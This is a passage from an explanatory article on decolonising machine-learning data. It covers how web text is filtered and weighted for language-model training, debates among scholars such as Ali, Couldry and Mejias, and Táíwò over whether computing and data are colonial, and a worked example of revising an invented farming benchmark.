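# Decolonising data in machine learning

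## How machine-learning data are made and what decolonisation means

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which programs learn patterns from examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers test these programs with evaluation data, which are questions paired with correct answers. A published set of these questions is called a benchmark. Most training and evaluation data come from a few rich, largely English-speaking places. Scholars who want to decolonise these data argue that the imbalance is a legacy of colonial power over what counts as knowledge, and that adding more data will not by itself undo it.

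Their argument uses terms from engineering and from the study of empire, and few readers know both fields. The engineering is easier to start with, because readers can follow a single document through the process.

### One web page on its way into a language model

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predicts the next piece of a text. Its training data are too large for anyone to read, so developers sort them automatically, using settings that people choose. Suppose a farming cooperative in western Kenya publishes a page in Swahili about when to sow sorghum.

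Crawlers, which are programs that follow links and copy what they find, collect web pages for training data. Most developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of these copies. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that the archive is not a random sample of the internet. Its crawlers started from addresses first chosen through a crowdsourcing effort in 2008, and it leans towards wikis, news sites and blogs. Site owners can, at least in principle, use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to keep out. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, the technical report on an open model from Swiss public institutions, go further than the file requires and also discard older copies of a page once its owner opts out. But developers treat the absence of an opt-out as permission, and Ziems and colleagues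 note that many people don't know their writing is in these archives.

Next, software strips the page down to plain text and a small classifier guesses the language. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, built a collection in more than 1,000 languages from the roughly 60% of Common Crawl documents that an English detector had turned away. Their classifier has labels for about 1,880 languages. If a language has no label, its pages either drop out or end up under some other language's name. The classifier also gives a confidence score with each guess, and someone has to say how much confidence is enough. For each language Penedo and colleagues set the cut-off at

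$$\min(0.9,\ \max(0.3,\ m-s)),$$

in which $m$ is the median score among pages that got that language's label and $s$ is the standard deviation of those scores. The cut-off therefore sits one standard deviation below the median, but never under 0.3 or over 0.9. In their trials with Swahili a cut-off of about 0.3 gave the best-scoring models, and it threw out almost 65% of the pages that bore the Swahili label. Many of those were presumably not Swahili at all, since less common languages on the web attract a lot of false labels. The cooperative's page might go with them.

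Automatic language identification is unreliable. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, asked speakers to label lines of web text in 109 language varieties, then tested eight language identifiers on this and five other test sets. They scored each tool by F1, which combines the share of the right lines a tool finds with the share of its finds that are right. Every tool scored 75% or lower on at least one set, even counting only the languages it covers. When the team used an English detector to clean their own data, it mistook so much Nigerian Pidgin for English that they had to exempt Pidgin from the check, along with Shona, Southern Sotho and two kinds of Gaelic. Annotators gave two different labels to 2,043 lines, and for 1,218 of these they disagreed over which kind of Arabic it was. Any list of languages therefore depends on someone's decision about where one language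 stops and the next begins.

Some developers want only English text. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) and *Olmo 3* (2025) both describe a filter that keeps a document only if a classifier scores it at 0.65 or more for English, so the filter would discard the Swahili page.

A document that survives the earlier steps then goes through a quality filter, a rule or classifier that determines which collected documents stay in. The rules are crude. They remove pages that are very short or repetitive, and Penedo and colleagues also require at least two words from a list of the language's most common words. They base several of their thresholds on the language's own Wikipedia, where it has one, so an encyclopedia becomes the standard for an ordinary page. Classifiers apply a more specific definition of quality. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) describes one trained to distinguish Wikipedia, textbooks,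 news and scientific articles from random web pages. *Apertus* (2025) describes the target for the first Apertus model as "structured and knowledge-rich" content, or educational content. For the newer model, Xu and colleagues keep the top-scoring 10% of documents in each of the 100 languages with the most data, and a 10% sample of the others.

Developers filter training text because models trained on filtered text score better with less computing. The gains can be small. *Apertus* records one trial in which drawing 30% of a small model's data from an educational collection raised its average score from 44.7% to 45.4%. That was the largest gain from any collection the team tried, and they adopted it. Researchers have also measured whose writing such filters tend to remove.

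Developers then decide how much of each source to use in training, a step called mixing. For most of the new training of Apertus 1.5, one English collection of educational web pages made up 47.5% of the text, and the main multilingual web collection made up 20.1%. In the last stage both shares fell, and mathematics and code together rose from 15% to about 41%. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* gives a simpler mix of 70% English and 30% all other languages combined. Developers can also weight documents differently within a collection. Penedo and colleagues repeat some pages up to ten times, depending on how many near-copies the crawl contained.

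Developers settle on such numbers largely by test scores. Xu and colleagues admitted a new source only if it improved a small trial model's results on a standard set of tests. *MobileLLM-R2* likewise describes using benchmarks to rank candidate mixtures. Its developers delete any document that shares a run of 13 words with a test question, so that the model is not trained on the answers, but the tests still influence which data it is trained on. Penedo and colleagues also selected the tests themselves, keeping 84 of the 197 they tried based on how steadily scores rose during training. They acknowledge that they did not examine how well translated tests fit the culture of the people who speak the language.

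Training itself is the most mechanical part. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and adjusts the model's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, so as to make

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

as small as possible. Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives it after seeing the tokens before it. People chose this objective, and nothing in it stands for whether a sentence is true, who wrote it or who had the right to pass it on. The sorghum page nudges the parameters a little and leaves no separate record of its authors.

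After its initial training, a language model can only continue text. To make it answer questions, developers tune it on sample instructions and replies, and then on judgements of which of two replies is better. Sometimes only a few people make these judgements. Ziems and colleagues report that Peking University hired 28 annotators for one widely known set. Another set came from more than 13,000 volunteers, but 89.1% of them were men and their median age was 26. For Apertus 1.5, a Chinese language model, Qwen, did the scoring instead of people. It rated replies from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and how well they followed the instruction, using a rubric that people had written. The smaller of the two Apertus 1.5 models then went through another round, in which a model critiqued its replies against a written charter.

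That charter is an unusually open example of a choice most developers make in private. Its drafters drew on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building, and *Apertus* describes a survey of 163 Swiss residents about its eleven articles. Average agreement was 97.3%, excluding those who were neutral or unsure. Such high agreement is unsurprising, since the articles cover things like accurate answers and courtesy. The respondents approved a text others had drafted, and nobody outside Switzerland took part, although people anywhere can use the model.

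The last stage is testing, which involves choosing which questions to ask and which answers to mark as right. Xu and colleagues use roughly 50 tasks, from school mathematics and coding to cultural knowledge and safety, and other language models mark some of the open-ended answers. Many of the same tests also guided earlier decisions, so if they reflect a narrow view of what is worth knowing, that view can shape the process from the beginning.

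### Colonialism, coloniality and two kinds of decolonisation

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) defines colonialism as taking territory, exploiting the land and its people's labour, and directly controlling their social life. Coloniality refers to the patterns of power that persist after colonial rule ends. The idea comes from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, and the paper lists the four areas in which he saw such power at work: authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge and subjectivity (roughly, people's sense of who they are). Arguments about data most often concern knowledge, followed closely by the economy.

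Territorial decolonisation is the end of foreign government over a place, as when British rule in Nigeria ended in 1960. English remained Nigeria's official language and the main language of its higher education. Structural decolonisation would mean undoing such inheritances in institutions, language and thought, and it has no obvious end date. "Decolonising data" refers to the structural kind. Mohamed and colleagues speak of coloniality when they recognise colonial characteristics in present-day activities. This is a weakness in the concept, because resemblance alone does not show that a present practice descends from a colonial one.

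Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that asks what knowledge is and what entitles someone to claim it. Decolonial writers often use the plural, "epistemologies", for what different peoples do in practice. In *Decolonising computing?*, Ali explains the term simply as "ways of thinking and knowing". In the fuller sense that matters for data, a way of knowing is a community's practice for gaining, checking, holding and passing on knowledge, including who is entitled to speak for it. A university chemist and a herbalist may agree that a certain bark brings down a fever but differ over what would prove it and whether a stranger may be told.

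"Western" is a less precise term. It describes anything that originates in the institutions of Western Europe and its settler offshoots, such as the United States, or that treats those institutions as the standard. Algebra is hard to classify because it is not Western by origin, but a model may well learn it from a Western textbook. Its name comes from the title of a book that al-Khwarizmi wrote in Baghdad in the ninth century, and Latin translators brought his work to Europe in the twelfth.

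Non-mainstream knowledge is knowledge that universities, publishers and the written web record poorly or do not treat as authoritative. The term does not mean the same as "non-Western". For example, Nigerians write newspapers for Nigerians about Nigerian affairs in English, a language that came with British rule. An English detector lets these papers through, and a quality filter that takes news as a model of good writing may well favour them. Market talk about the same events, in Pidgin, is much less likely to pass these filters. A Welsh hill farmer's feel for the weather is Western but hardly mainstream. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn against dividing the world into "the West and the rest". The labels are useful for describing which way a dataset leans, but much less useful for classifying a particular text or idea.

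### From postcolonial computing to language models

The critique predates today's chatbots. In 2010 Lilly Irani and colleagues proposed "postcolonial computing", a way of thinking about technology design across cultures and unequal power. Two years later Paul Dourish and Scott Mainwaring found a "colonial impulse" in ubiquitous computing, the project of building computers into everyday surroundings. Ali set out a programme for decolonial computing in two papers, *Towards a Decolonial Computing* (2014) and *A Brief Introduction to Decolonial Computing* (2016), asking who is doing the computing and from where. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias added the thesis of data colonialism in 2019, drawing attention to the taking of data for profit. In 2020 Mohamed and colleagues, two of them at the AI company DeepMind, applied these ideas to AI research. Language models have since made the collection and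 filtering of text the centre of the dispute. Some of the concern has also spread to researchers who do not write as decolonial theorists. In a survey of the field, Ziems and colleagues at Stanford describe training data as a story about "whose voices become computationally legible and whose are overwritten or erased".

Critics disagree, often without saying so, about where the fault lies. The problem may be that data are missing, in which case the cooperative's page needs a better language identifier and a fairer quality filter, and the web needs more pages like it. Or the problem may be how developers take data, since they neither asked the farmers nor gave them anything in return. In that case, a perfect filter would only help developers take more. A deeper doubt concerns the idea of knowledge as data. Knowing when to sow may depend on a particular hillside and on a person whom the neighbours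 trust to read it, and it is not clear that a page of text could capture that, even if the farmers shared it willingly. A larger crawl might help with the first problem while making the second worse, and it would not address the third.

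## The argument that computing and its data are colonial

Developers could deal with much of what happened to the sorghum page one repair at a time. A more sweeping complaint is that computing itself is colonial, however carefully people do it. The plainest argument for this comes from a lecturer in computing at Britain's Open University. Ali (2016), in *A Brief Introduction to Decolonial Computing*, reasons roughly as follows:

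1. There is no modernity without colonialism.
2. Computing is modern.
3. Therefore computing is colonial.

The word "modernity" is central to Ali's argument. Following the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, Ali uses it to mean a world economy that took shape after Columbus's voyage of 1492, with European states at its core and the peoples they colonised at its periphery. The core took land, labour, materials and knowledge from the periphery. European thinkers meanwhile described their own societies as free, rational and advancing, and Ali regards colonial rule as the hidden side of that story rather than a regrettable exception to it. Formal colonial rule had largely ended by the end of the 1960s, but colonisers had spent centuries sorting people and knowledge into ranked categories. Ali argues that these habits outlived the empires and appear in today's technology.

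Midway through the essay, Ali writes that decolonial thinkers might call computing "colonial through and through". By the end, Ali makes the milder and much more defensible claim that computing is colonial "in some sense", because it rests on colonialism and still embodies aspects of it.

### Where Ali parts from postcolonial computing

Irani and colleagues, and then Dourish and Mainwaring, had already looked for traces of empire in the design of computers. Ali agrees with much of what they found but objects that they are "completely silent" on race and discuss culture and power instead. The decolonial theorists Ali follows hold that race, more than capital, organises the world-system, so on their view an account of colonial computing that omits race leaves out the most important factor.

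Ali's example is the human body. Researchers in ubiquitous computing design for a user who has hands, makes gestures and stands somewhere in a room. Ali objects that this imagined body has no race, although the people who imagined it were mostly white, male and Western. That sounds rather abstract, but in a later talk Ali mentioned automatic soap dispensers that respond to white hands and not to black ones. Presumably the engineers thought they were designing for hands in general and tried the sensor on pale ones. Asking who is designing, and from where, might well have caught the fault. (It would have caught it without any theory of modernity, too.)

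The other omission is reparations. Dourish and Mainwaring did write that designers who ask only what to build tomorrow lose sight of their responsibility for "what we built yesterday", but Ali asks who "we" are. Ali describes the colonial traffic in land, goods and enslaved people as an earlier "internet of things", and the descendants of those who ran it are not in the same position as the descendants of those who were enslaved. Ali's essay raises reparations but doesn't work out who would owe what to whom.

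Ali also calls postcolonial theory "a Eurocentric critique of Eurocentrism", because it relies on French philosophers such as Foucault and Derrida. Ali's own essay is open to a similar criticism, since it relies on Wallerstein, an American, and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger.

In practice, Ali asks people who build or study computing to consider who and where they are when they do it. He also asks them to try to build systems with and for people at the periphery, drawing on what those people know, to shift power away from the core. A developer could agree to both requests without believing that computing is thoroughly colonial.

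### Does the argument work?

Ali's history, even if it is right, connects computing to empire only loosely. Ali traces computing back to Charles Babbage's calculating engines in early nineteenth-century Britain, connects these to the Industrial Revolution, and connects the Industrial Revolution to empire. The history then runs through Alan Turing's wartime work to ARPANET, the American military network from which the internet grew. Ali said in the talk that all of this took place against the backdrop of some imperial or military struggle. But almost everything in nineteenth-century Britain happened against a backdrop of empire, including the campaign to abolish slavery. And the backdrop to ARPANET was the Cold War, which was a different sort of struggle from the conquest of Peru.

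A closer connection would still not settle the matter, because where something came from doesn't establish what it does now. Philosophers call the mistake of assuming that it does the genetic fallacy. The cooperative's page about sorghum travels over a network that developed from a military one, but nobody would call the page a military document. Origins matter when something carries the old pattern forward. In computing, that something may be the dominance of English. British and then American power spread the language, it came to dominate the web, and developers now run English detectors that discard pages in Swahili. Researchers can check each of these steps, and the account could be right or wrong whether or not computing as a whole is colonial.

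The history of data collection also gives this argument mixed support. The historical study *Datafication, Power and Control in Development* gives examples of colonial empires extracting data on people and resources and turning them into commodities, but also of national governments and trade organisations doing the same.

The word "modern" is also ambiguous. Computing is modern in the everyday sense of being recent, but Ali's argument works only if it is modern in Wallerstein's sense, as part of a system that Europeans built on their colonies. If being recent is enough, then vaccines, bicycles and trade unions are colonial too, as are the nationalist movements that ended colonial rule and decolonial theory, which developed in late twentieth-century universities. Some decolonial writers might accept the whole list, but then calling computing colonial doesn't distinguish it from other recent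 things, and gives a developer no reason to prefer one quality filter to another. The argument also moves wrongly from the whole to its parts. Just as a heavy machine can have light parts, a world economy may have depended on colonies without everything in it being colonial.

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, who teaches at Cornell University, rejects the other premise, that modernity and colonialism are inseparable. Hull (2023), in *A decolonisation that dare not speak its name*, reports that Táíwò thinks the prevailing view of colonialism is negative and ought to be. He objects to how much the word "decolonisation" now covers, and Táíwò (2022), in *Against Decolonisation*, asks whether it may be time to discard the word in philosophy and elsewhere. *Against Decolonization*, a review essay on the book, explains that he supports decolonisation in its original sense of political and economic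 self-government, but opposes the version that extends to culture and ideas, under which formerly colonised people should give up anything with "even the slightest whiff of the colonial past".

Táíwò's main objection is that this takes away the agency of the people it means to free. It treats Africans as if they could only have had modern ideas forced on them, and could not have judged some of those ideas good and made them their own. He calls the opposition between "Western/modern" and "African/traditional" a false binary, and points out that such pairs don't compare like with like, since "the West" is an idea and Africa is a place. In an earlier book, *How Colonialism Preempted Modernity in Africa*, he had argued that colonial rule cut short a modernity that Africans were already taking up. If he is right, a programmer in Nairobi who trains a model is neither borrowing from Europe nor submitting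 to it. That fits the history of computing quite well, since the word "algorithm" comes from al-Khwarizmi's name.

Not everyone recognises the position Táíwò attacks. In an angry reply in the Sunday News, a Zimbabwean paper, one writer points out that almost all published decolonial thinkers reject a return to life before colonisation. But Táíwò did not invent this position, since the reviewer in African Arguments' *Is it time to abandon decolonisation?* has met people who think Africans should give up "English" names. This reviewer reads the book more as a warning against using decolonisation as a buzzword than as a reason to drop the idea.

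A decolonial writer could better answer that the claim is about arrangements still in force, such as who owns the servers, whose language the filter expects, and who gets paid and how much, rather than about the origins of ideas. Someone could accept everything Táíwò says about ideas and still find those arrangements unjust. A reviewer of his book, in *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò. Against Decolonisation*, considers it "scarcely debatable" that structures of domination persist after colonial rule, but wonders whether writing against them changes anything.

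But this answer defends the claim by changing it. It replaces a deduction from the word "modern" with a set of claims about particular arrangements, each of which needs its own evidence. Ali seems to have moved some way in this direction. In the later talk, Ali doubted that decolonising applies to "anything and everything" and said that the case has to be made separately for each phenomenon.

Ali also confessed to "possibly agnosticism" about whether computing can be decolonised at all. This doubt is separate from whether computing is colonial, and may be more troubling for anyone hoping to fix datasets. Ali took up an essay by Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum on the "seductive diversion" of solving bias. Suppose a face-recognition system works badly on black faces because its training data contain few of them. Adding more will make it more accurate. But if police mostly point such systems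 at black neighbourhoods, greater accuracy means closer surveillance of the people the new data were meant to include. Powles and Nissenbaum complain that the proposed remedy is always to fix the system and never to do without one. If computing were entirely colonial, doing without it might be the only remedy left, though Ali does not go so far as to say this.

### Five places to look

Mohamed and colleagues offer the case-by-case evidence that Ali's argument lacks. They use the term "algorithmic coloniality" for the way algorithms carry colonial patterns into areas such as resource allocation, labour markets and relations between states. They name five "sites of coloniality", cases of structural inequality that can be traced historically as continuations of colonial inequality. This makes the claim testable, or at least more testable than before, because researchers can examine each site.

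Algorithmic decision systems are the most familiar site. The paper's examples include predictive policing in Delhi, Kenya's biometric identity scheme and American policing software trained on records of discriminatory policing. National AI policy is another site. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa were among the countries that refused to sign a declaration on data flows, because they thought it did not reflect their priorities. A third site is international development, where donors present AI as a solution to poverty and may repeat an old paternalism.

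Beta-testing, the fourth, means trying out unfinished software on real users. Mohamed and colleagues object to organisations that do this in countries with weaker laws, a practice known as ethics dumping, and they recall that British colonies served as laboratories for new medical and scientific methods. Their main example is Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy, which they say developed its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in American and British elections. But the Brexit referendum and the election of Donald Trump both took place in 2016, so only the Nigerian election could have been a rehearsal for them, which weakens the example.

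New Zealand is a better example because the colonial link is direct. According to the paper, the government's predictive tools for child welfare initially targeted Māori families. The state that British settlers founded was trying out software on the people those settlers had colonised.

The remaining site is ghost work, the labelling and checking of data by people whom users never see. It bears most directly on how developers make training data. *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power* (Muldoon and Wu, 2023) describes a well-documented case in Kenya, drawing on reporting by the journalist Billy Perrigo. OpenAI wanted to reduce the harmful content that ChatGPT produced, so it needed people to read and label such content. It hired Sama, a San Francisco firm that employs workers in Kenya and Uganda, calls itself an "ethical AI" company and claims to have lifted 50,000 people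 in East Africa out of poverty. The labellers worked nine-hour shifts and read descriptions of child sexual abuse, bestiality, murder, suicide and torture. Some said afterwards that the work had scarred them mentally.

Unlike most people who do this work on big online platforms, the workers had employment contracts. They earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, depending on performance. Muldoon and Wu compare this with the minimum wage of $1.52 for a receptionist in Nairobi, which may overstate the gap a little because legal minimums are normally set before tax.

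The work was grim and badly paid, but calling it colonial requires further argument. Mohamed and colleagues argue that companies can move work to countries where labour is cheap and regulation is weak, that colonial history helped create these conditions, and that many ghost workers live in former colonies. They call the situation complicated because the work also brings economic development and flexible hours. Muldoon and Wu add that, outside the United States, the largest numbers of these workers are in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Indonesia and the Philippines, all of which are former colonies.

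Where data workers live is weak evidence of a specifically colonial cause, because most places are former colonies. Ali quotes an estimate that by the 1930s European colonies and former colonies covered 84.6% of the world's land. The United States, which has a great many of these workers, is a former colony itself. Mohamed and colleagues also mention data labelling by prisoners as an extreme case, and those prisoners were in Finland. The evidence would be stronger if the work followed old imperial ties, with English-language jobs going to former British colonies and French-language jobs to former French ones, even when other poor countries could do them just as cheaply. Neither paper makes that comparison. In Kenya's case the language does suggest a link, since people in Nairobi can label English text largely because the British once ruled there. Whatever the historical explanation, the labellers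 had reason to complain about their pay and their nightmares.

Muldoon and Wu treat the Kenyan case as one part of a "colonial matrix of power", Quijano's name for the connections among his four areas of power. They trace AI's supply chain from minerals to well-paid software jobs in rich countries, noting that about 60% of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronics, comes from Africa. They argue that at each stage poorer countries bear most of the burden and Western companies take most of the profit. They also argue that this division of labour goes along with a Western idea of objective knowledge, which developers build into AI and present as universal. Trade and wage figures are relevant to the first argument, while the second needs evidence about the contents of datasets and models' outputs.

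Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their own tools. Their warning about "the West and the rest" applies to their own model of a powerful centre and a dependent periphery. They also warn against grand histories of injustice and speaking for the oppressed, and recommend drawing on economics, psychology and literary history as a corrective. They allow for several ideas of what decolonising would involve, not all of which reject Western knowledge. Muldoon and Wu likewise do not want readers to conclude that everything Western is bad and everything else is liberating.

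### Data as a new kind of land

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias moved the colonial claim from computers to data. In *Today’s colonial data grab is deepening global inequalities*, Couldry and Mejias (2024) begin with everyday examples, such as an employer that scores a worker's every gesture, a school platform that keeps a permanent record of a child's mistakes, and a fitness app that sells what a woman has recorded about her health. Their thesis of data colonialism is that companies now treat human life as colonisers once treated land, as theirs to take.

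In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias (2021) use the term "data colonialism" literally. Geographers had used it in 2016 as a metaphor for a process that they explained by capitalism. Couldry and Mejias reply that capitalism itself grew out of colonialism. Seized land and forced labour supplied the cotton mills, and factory owners later used methods of controlling workers that plantation owners had developed. Couldry and Mejias propose that taking data is a resource grab "on a par with the landgrab", and that it may prepare the way for a new form of capitalism, as the landgrab did for industrial capitalism.

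Couldry and Mejias's thesis is broader than its rivals because it doesn't depend on a place having been a colony. Companies can take data from people's lives anywhere. The sociologist Michael Kwet uses "digital colonialism" to mean that American technology companies extend an older economic imperialism, especially in southern Africa. Mirca Madianou's "technocolonialism" concerns the data that aid agencies gather from refugees and others in poorer countries. Couldry and Mejias (2025) have since applied their idea to the United States in *Data colonialism comes home to the US*.

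Data colonialism is a broad concept, and Brevini, Fubara-Manuel, Le Ludec and colleagues worry in *Critiques of Data Colonialism* that it flattens the difference between consumers in the West and people who produce data for a living in postcolonial states. A Londoner whose phone's location data is sold and a Kenyan paid $1.32 an hour to read about torture would both count as colonised. Couldry and Mejias say the consequences are worse where data extraction overlaps with the legacy of older colonialism, but the concept still includes the Londoner.

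The historian Quinn Slobodian makes a related complaint in *Digital Bandung*, published in The Ideas Letter. Couldry and Mejias compare the terms and conditions on a website with the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read to Indigenous people, in a language they did not understand, before dispossessing them. Slobodian replies that people under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, whereas most users need someone else to tell them that a company is harvesting their data. Users also get pleasure from their phones, and more than half of Americans have money in the big technology companies, often through a pension. He suggests calling such users "creoles", people who are partly exploited and partly beneficiaries, rather than "natives". His argument is persuasive about Americans but less so about the members of a farming cooperative in western Kenya, who probably don't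 have pensions invested in these companies.

María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord argued that data companies do not use the brutal violence that marked colonial rule, and that "data extractivism" would be a more accurate name. Couldry and Mejias concede the difference but reply that colonisers used many methods, including law and scientific classification. They see the core of colonialism as a vision of the world's resources that allowed a few people to claim them all, not as violence.

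This reply makes it harder for Couldry and Mejias to answer Calzati (2020), who accuses them of essentialism in *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"*. Calzati argues that they treat "colonialism", the data industry and even the self as having a fixed nature, and so lose sight of the particular material histories that produced each of them. Couldry and Mejias find it curious that anyone would see a general theory as itself colonising. They say they observe that companies push the same ideas about data everywhere, but don't assume that events then unfold in the same way everywhere. This is a good answer to the complaint that they ignore local differences, but it doesn't answer the charge of essentialism, because saying what lies at the core of colonialism, across five centuries and several empires, gives it an essence.

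In *Uneven development*, a 2026 commentary, Orit Halpern suggests an approach that both sides could probably accept. She thinks colonial logics shape today's data systems, though not always directly, and warns that broad analogies between empires and platforms oversimplify history. She wants researchers to study specific colonial regimes and how they used their archives, then trace what survived, what changed and what ended. For language models, that might mean tracing one item, such as a colonial census category or a missionary's spelling of a language, into a present-day dataset. This would be slow work, but it could show that current data practices descend from colonial ones, whereas Couldry and Mejias mostly show that the two are similar.

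A different objection comes from within decolonial thought. Densua Mumford, whose criticism Muldoon and Wu report and largely share, argues that data colonialism explains the taking of resources but gives too little attention to what Quijano and his colleagues cared about most. Their central charge was that Europeans treated their own standpoint as the objective view and used this to justify destroying other ways of knowing. A strict privacy law or payment could satisfy someone who objects to extraction, but neither would answer the charge about knowledge if developers paid the sorghum farmers properly and then ran their page through a filter that uses an encyclopedia as the standard of good writing.

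Couldry and Mejias also discuss knowledge in the article that Mumford criticised. They quote Quijano on how one people's vision came to pass for "universal rationality", and they say that any struggle over data is also a struggle over knowledge. But they use this to support an argument that is mainly about extraction. Knowledge is much more central for Paola Ricaurte, a scholar of data and power who also uses the term data colonialism. In her model, as Mohamed and colleagues summarise it, the belief that data are the way to know the world is itself an expression of coloniality. Those who hold it impose "ways of being, thinking, and feeling" and deny that there are alternatives. She connects this with a long history of violence against women, Indigenous peoples and ethnic groups. Her version is more relevant to what a language model learns than Couldry and Mejias's land-grab argument, though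 a sceptic could fairly ask how to measure an imposed way of feeling.

None of these theories of extraction accounts for the most obvious fault in training data, which is that it leaves people and places out. Sadowski, commenting on the same article as Halpern, asks how to account for those that nobody turns into data. The comparison to a land grab fits poorly when a crawler never visited a page or a language classifier discarded it.

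### Where China fits

China is hard to fit into a picture with the West at the centre and former colonies at the edge. Muldoon and Wu acknowledge that European powers exploited China and that it has since pursued its own expansionism, including in Africa. At the bottom of the AI supply chain they describe, China still looks like part of the periphery, with enormous lakes of toxic waste from open-pit mining in the Bayan Obo district. It looks more like a centre at the top of the chain, where Chinese companies are leading makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Slobodian observes that China has also built its own hardware, software and apps, except for the most advanced AI chips. China influences AI development in Europe too, since the Swiss makers of Apertus 1.5 relied on the Chinese model Qwen to grade replies.

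One response is to count China as part of the core. Ali says that China and India are increasingly entangled in it. That seems accurate, but it weakens the claim that race organises the system. Europeans ranked Chinese people below themselves, so if Chinese companies can now join the core, race can't fully explain who belongs there.

China is less of a problem for Couldry and Mejias, because their thesis never required the coloniser to be Western. They describe data colonialism as having two poles, China and the West, and have helped to start a Non-Aligned Technologies Movement to resist both. But including China partly weakens the link they draw to historical colonialism, since Chinese companies did not inherit an empire from Spain or Britain. If Chinese companies collect data much as American ones do, the likelier causes are features they share now, such as large platforms, the pursuit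 of profit and governments that want information. Calzati, who uses China to support the charge of essentialism, proposes a shared "abstracted digital rationality" instead of a colonial inheritance. Couldry and Mejias could answer that profit-seeking companies are themselves a legacy of colonialism, wherever they now operate. But that reply repeats the argument from origins, which is no stronger for China than it was for Babbage.

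Evidence is also limited, and Couldry and Mejias note that research on what Chinese companies are doing in Africa and elsewhere in the Global South had yet to be done when they wrote. Kwet argues that American technology companies have much more global power than Chinese ones, which would keep the centre roughly where the older theory put it. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist of digital labour, warns against calling every unequal relation between countries neocolonial, partly because this treats the weaker country as a mere victim with no agency, and Táíwò would presumably agree.

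The example of China is a much weaker objection to the claim about knowledge. If Chinese developers train on the same English-heavy crawls as everyone else and rank their models by the same benchmarks, a Western standard of what is worth knowing could persist in their models. If instead their models draw on different sources and give recognisably different answers, the standard is less universal than its critics fear. Researchers can find out which is the case by examining the training data and the models' answers.

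## What decolonising a dataset could mean

Knowing how far a dataset leans towards the West doesn't tell anyone what to do about it. A team that wanted to decolonise one could add to it, re-mark it, hand it over or delete it, and there are decolonial arguments for all of these. Mohamed and colleagues distinguish three views of what structural decolonisation asks for:

- The decentring view rejects imitation of the West and rebuilds knowledge around other histories, problems and solutions. The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, for instance, wanted to replace English as the unquestioned medium of teaching.
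- The additive-inclusive view keeps existing knowledge, recognises the value of other approaches and supports places where people can develop new ways of creating knowledge.
- The engagement view looks at science from the margins and asks whose interests it serves, whom it leaves out and whom it silences.

Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, offers a more ambitious view, in which decolonising AI would mean abolishing the political, ecological and epistemic borders that people create or reinforce when they design and build it. Mollema takes the term "disenclosure" from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe, who borrowed it from Jean-Luc Nancy and uses it for bringing down the borders that colonial rule put up in land, body and mind.

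These views are easier to compare on a single dataset. Suppose a European university has a benchmark of 10,000 questions about farming in western Kenya. Its staff took 9,500 of them from textbooks and agronomy manuals, and 500 from local sources such as the sorghum cooperative's Swahili pages and calls to a radio programme. They sorted the questions under crops, soils, pests and fertiliser, and they mark an answer right if it agrees with the manuals. This dataset is invented, but *AgriGPT* (2025) describes a real farming benchmark of 12,780 questions, for which experts defined 13 kinds of task before software generated candidate questions to fit them.

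### Adding 2,000 local questions

The university now collects 2,000 more questions from local sources. The local share rises from 5% to

$$\frac{500+2{,}000}{10{,}000+2{,}000}\approx 20.8\%.$$

Each new question also increases the total, so the share rises more and more slowly. The university would need 9,000 new questions to reach half by addition alone.

The 2,000 questions would do some good. Suppose a model gets 90% of the textbook questions right and 40% of the local ones. It scores 87.5% on the old benchmark, which hides the weakness, and 79.6% on the larger one. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that as long as benchmarks reflect Western knowledge, developers have little reason to pay for data from elsewhere, because it won't raise their scores. Making a fifth of the questions local would give them a reason to pay for it.

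But the university has not changed the answer key. Suppose the growers and the manuals disagree on 30% of the local questions, and the staff still mark by the manuals. A model that gives the growers' answers would lose 1.5 percentage points for them on the old benchmark and 6.25 on the larger one, so adding local questions has increased the penalty for local answers.

Branford and Kraft worry that developers will admit difference only where it fits "the prevailing evaluative norms", and will leave out a community's own idea of a good model or a harmful answer. The 2,000 questions therefore meet only the additive view, and only part of it, since Mohamed and colleagues also want new ways of creating knowledge to flourish. To succeed on this view, a dataset would need enough local questions to affect what developers do, and local people would need the means to keep producing knowledge in their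 own ways. Adding a few hundred questions that let the university advertise its coverage of Africa would be a failure.

### Changing the categories and the answer key

The staff could decentre the dataset without adding any questions. They could sort the original 10,000 by the decisions a household makes over a year, such as what to plant, store and sell, instead of by the departments of an agricultural college. They would also have to reconsider which answers are right.

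A dataset can be decolonised without treating whatever a farmer believes as true. Suppose it includes a question about which of two sorghum varieties is better. In a normal year the first yields 2 tonnes a hectare and the second 1.2. In a drought the first yields 0.2 and the second 0.8. These figures are invented, but the trade-off is familiar. If one year in four brings drought, the first variety averages 1.55 tonnes and the second 1.1, so the first is the right answer in a manual written to maximise average yield. A family that has one hectare and goes hungry on less than 0.6 tonnes would sensibly choose the second. The family and the manual's writers would agree on every measurement but disagree about whether the crop is meant to maximise average yield or prevent hunger in a drought.

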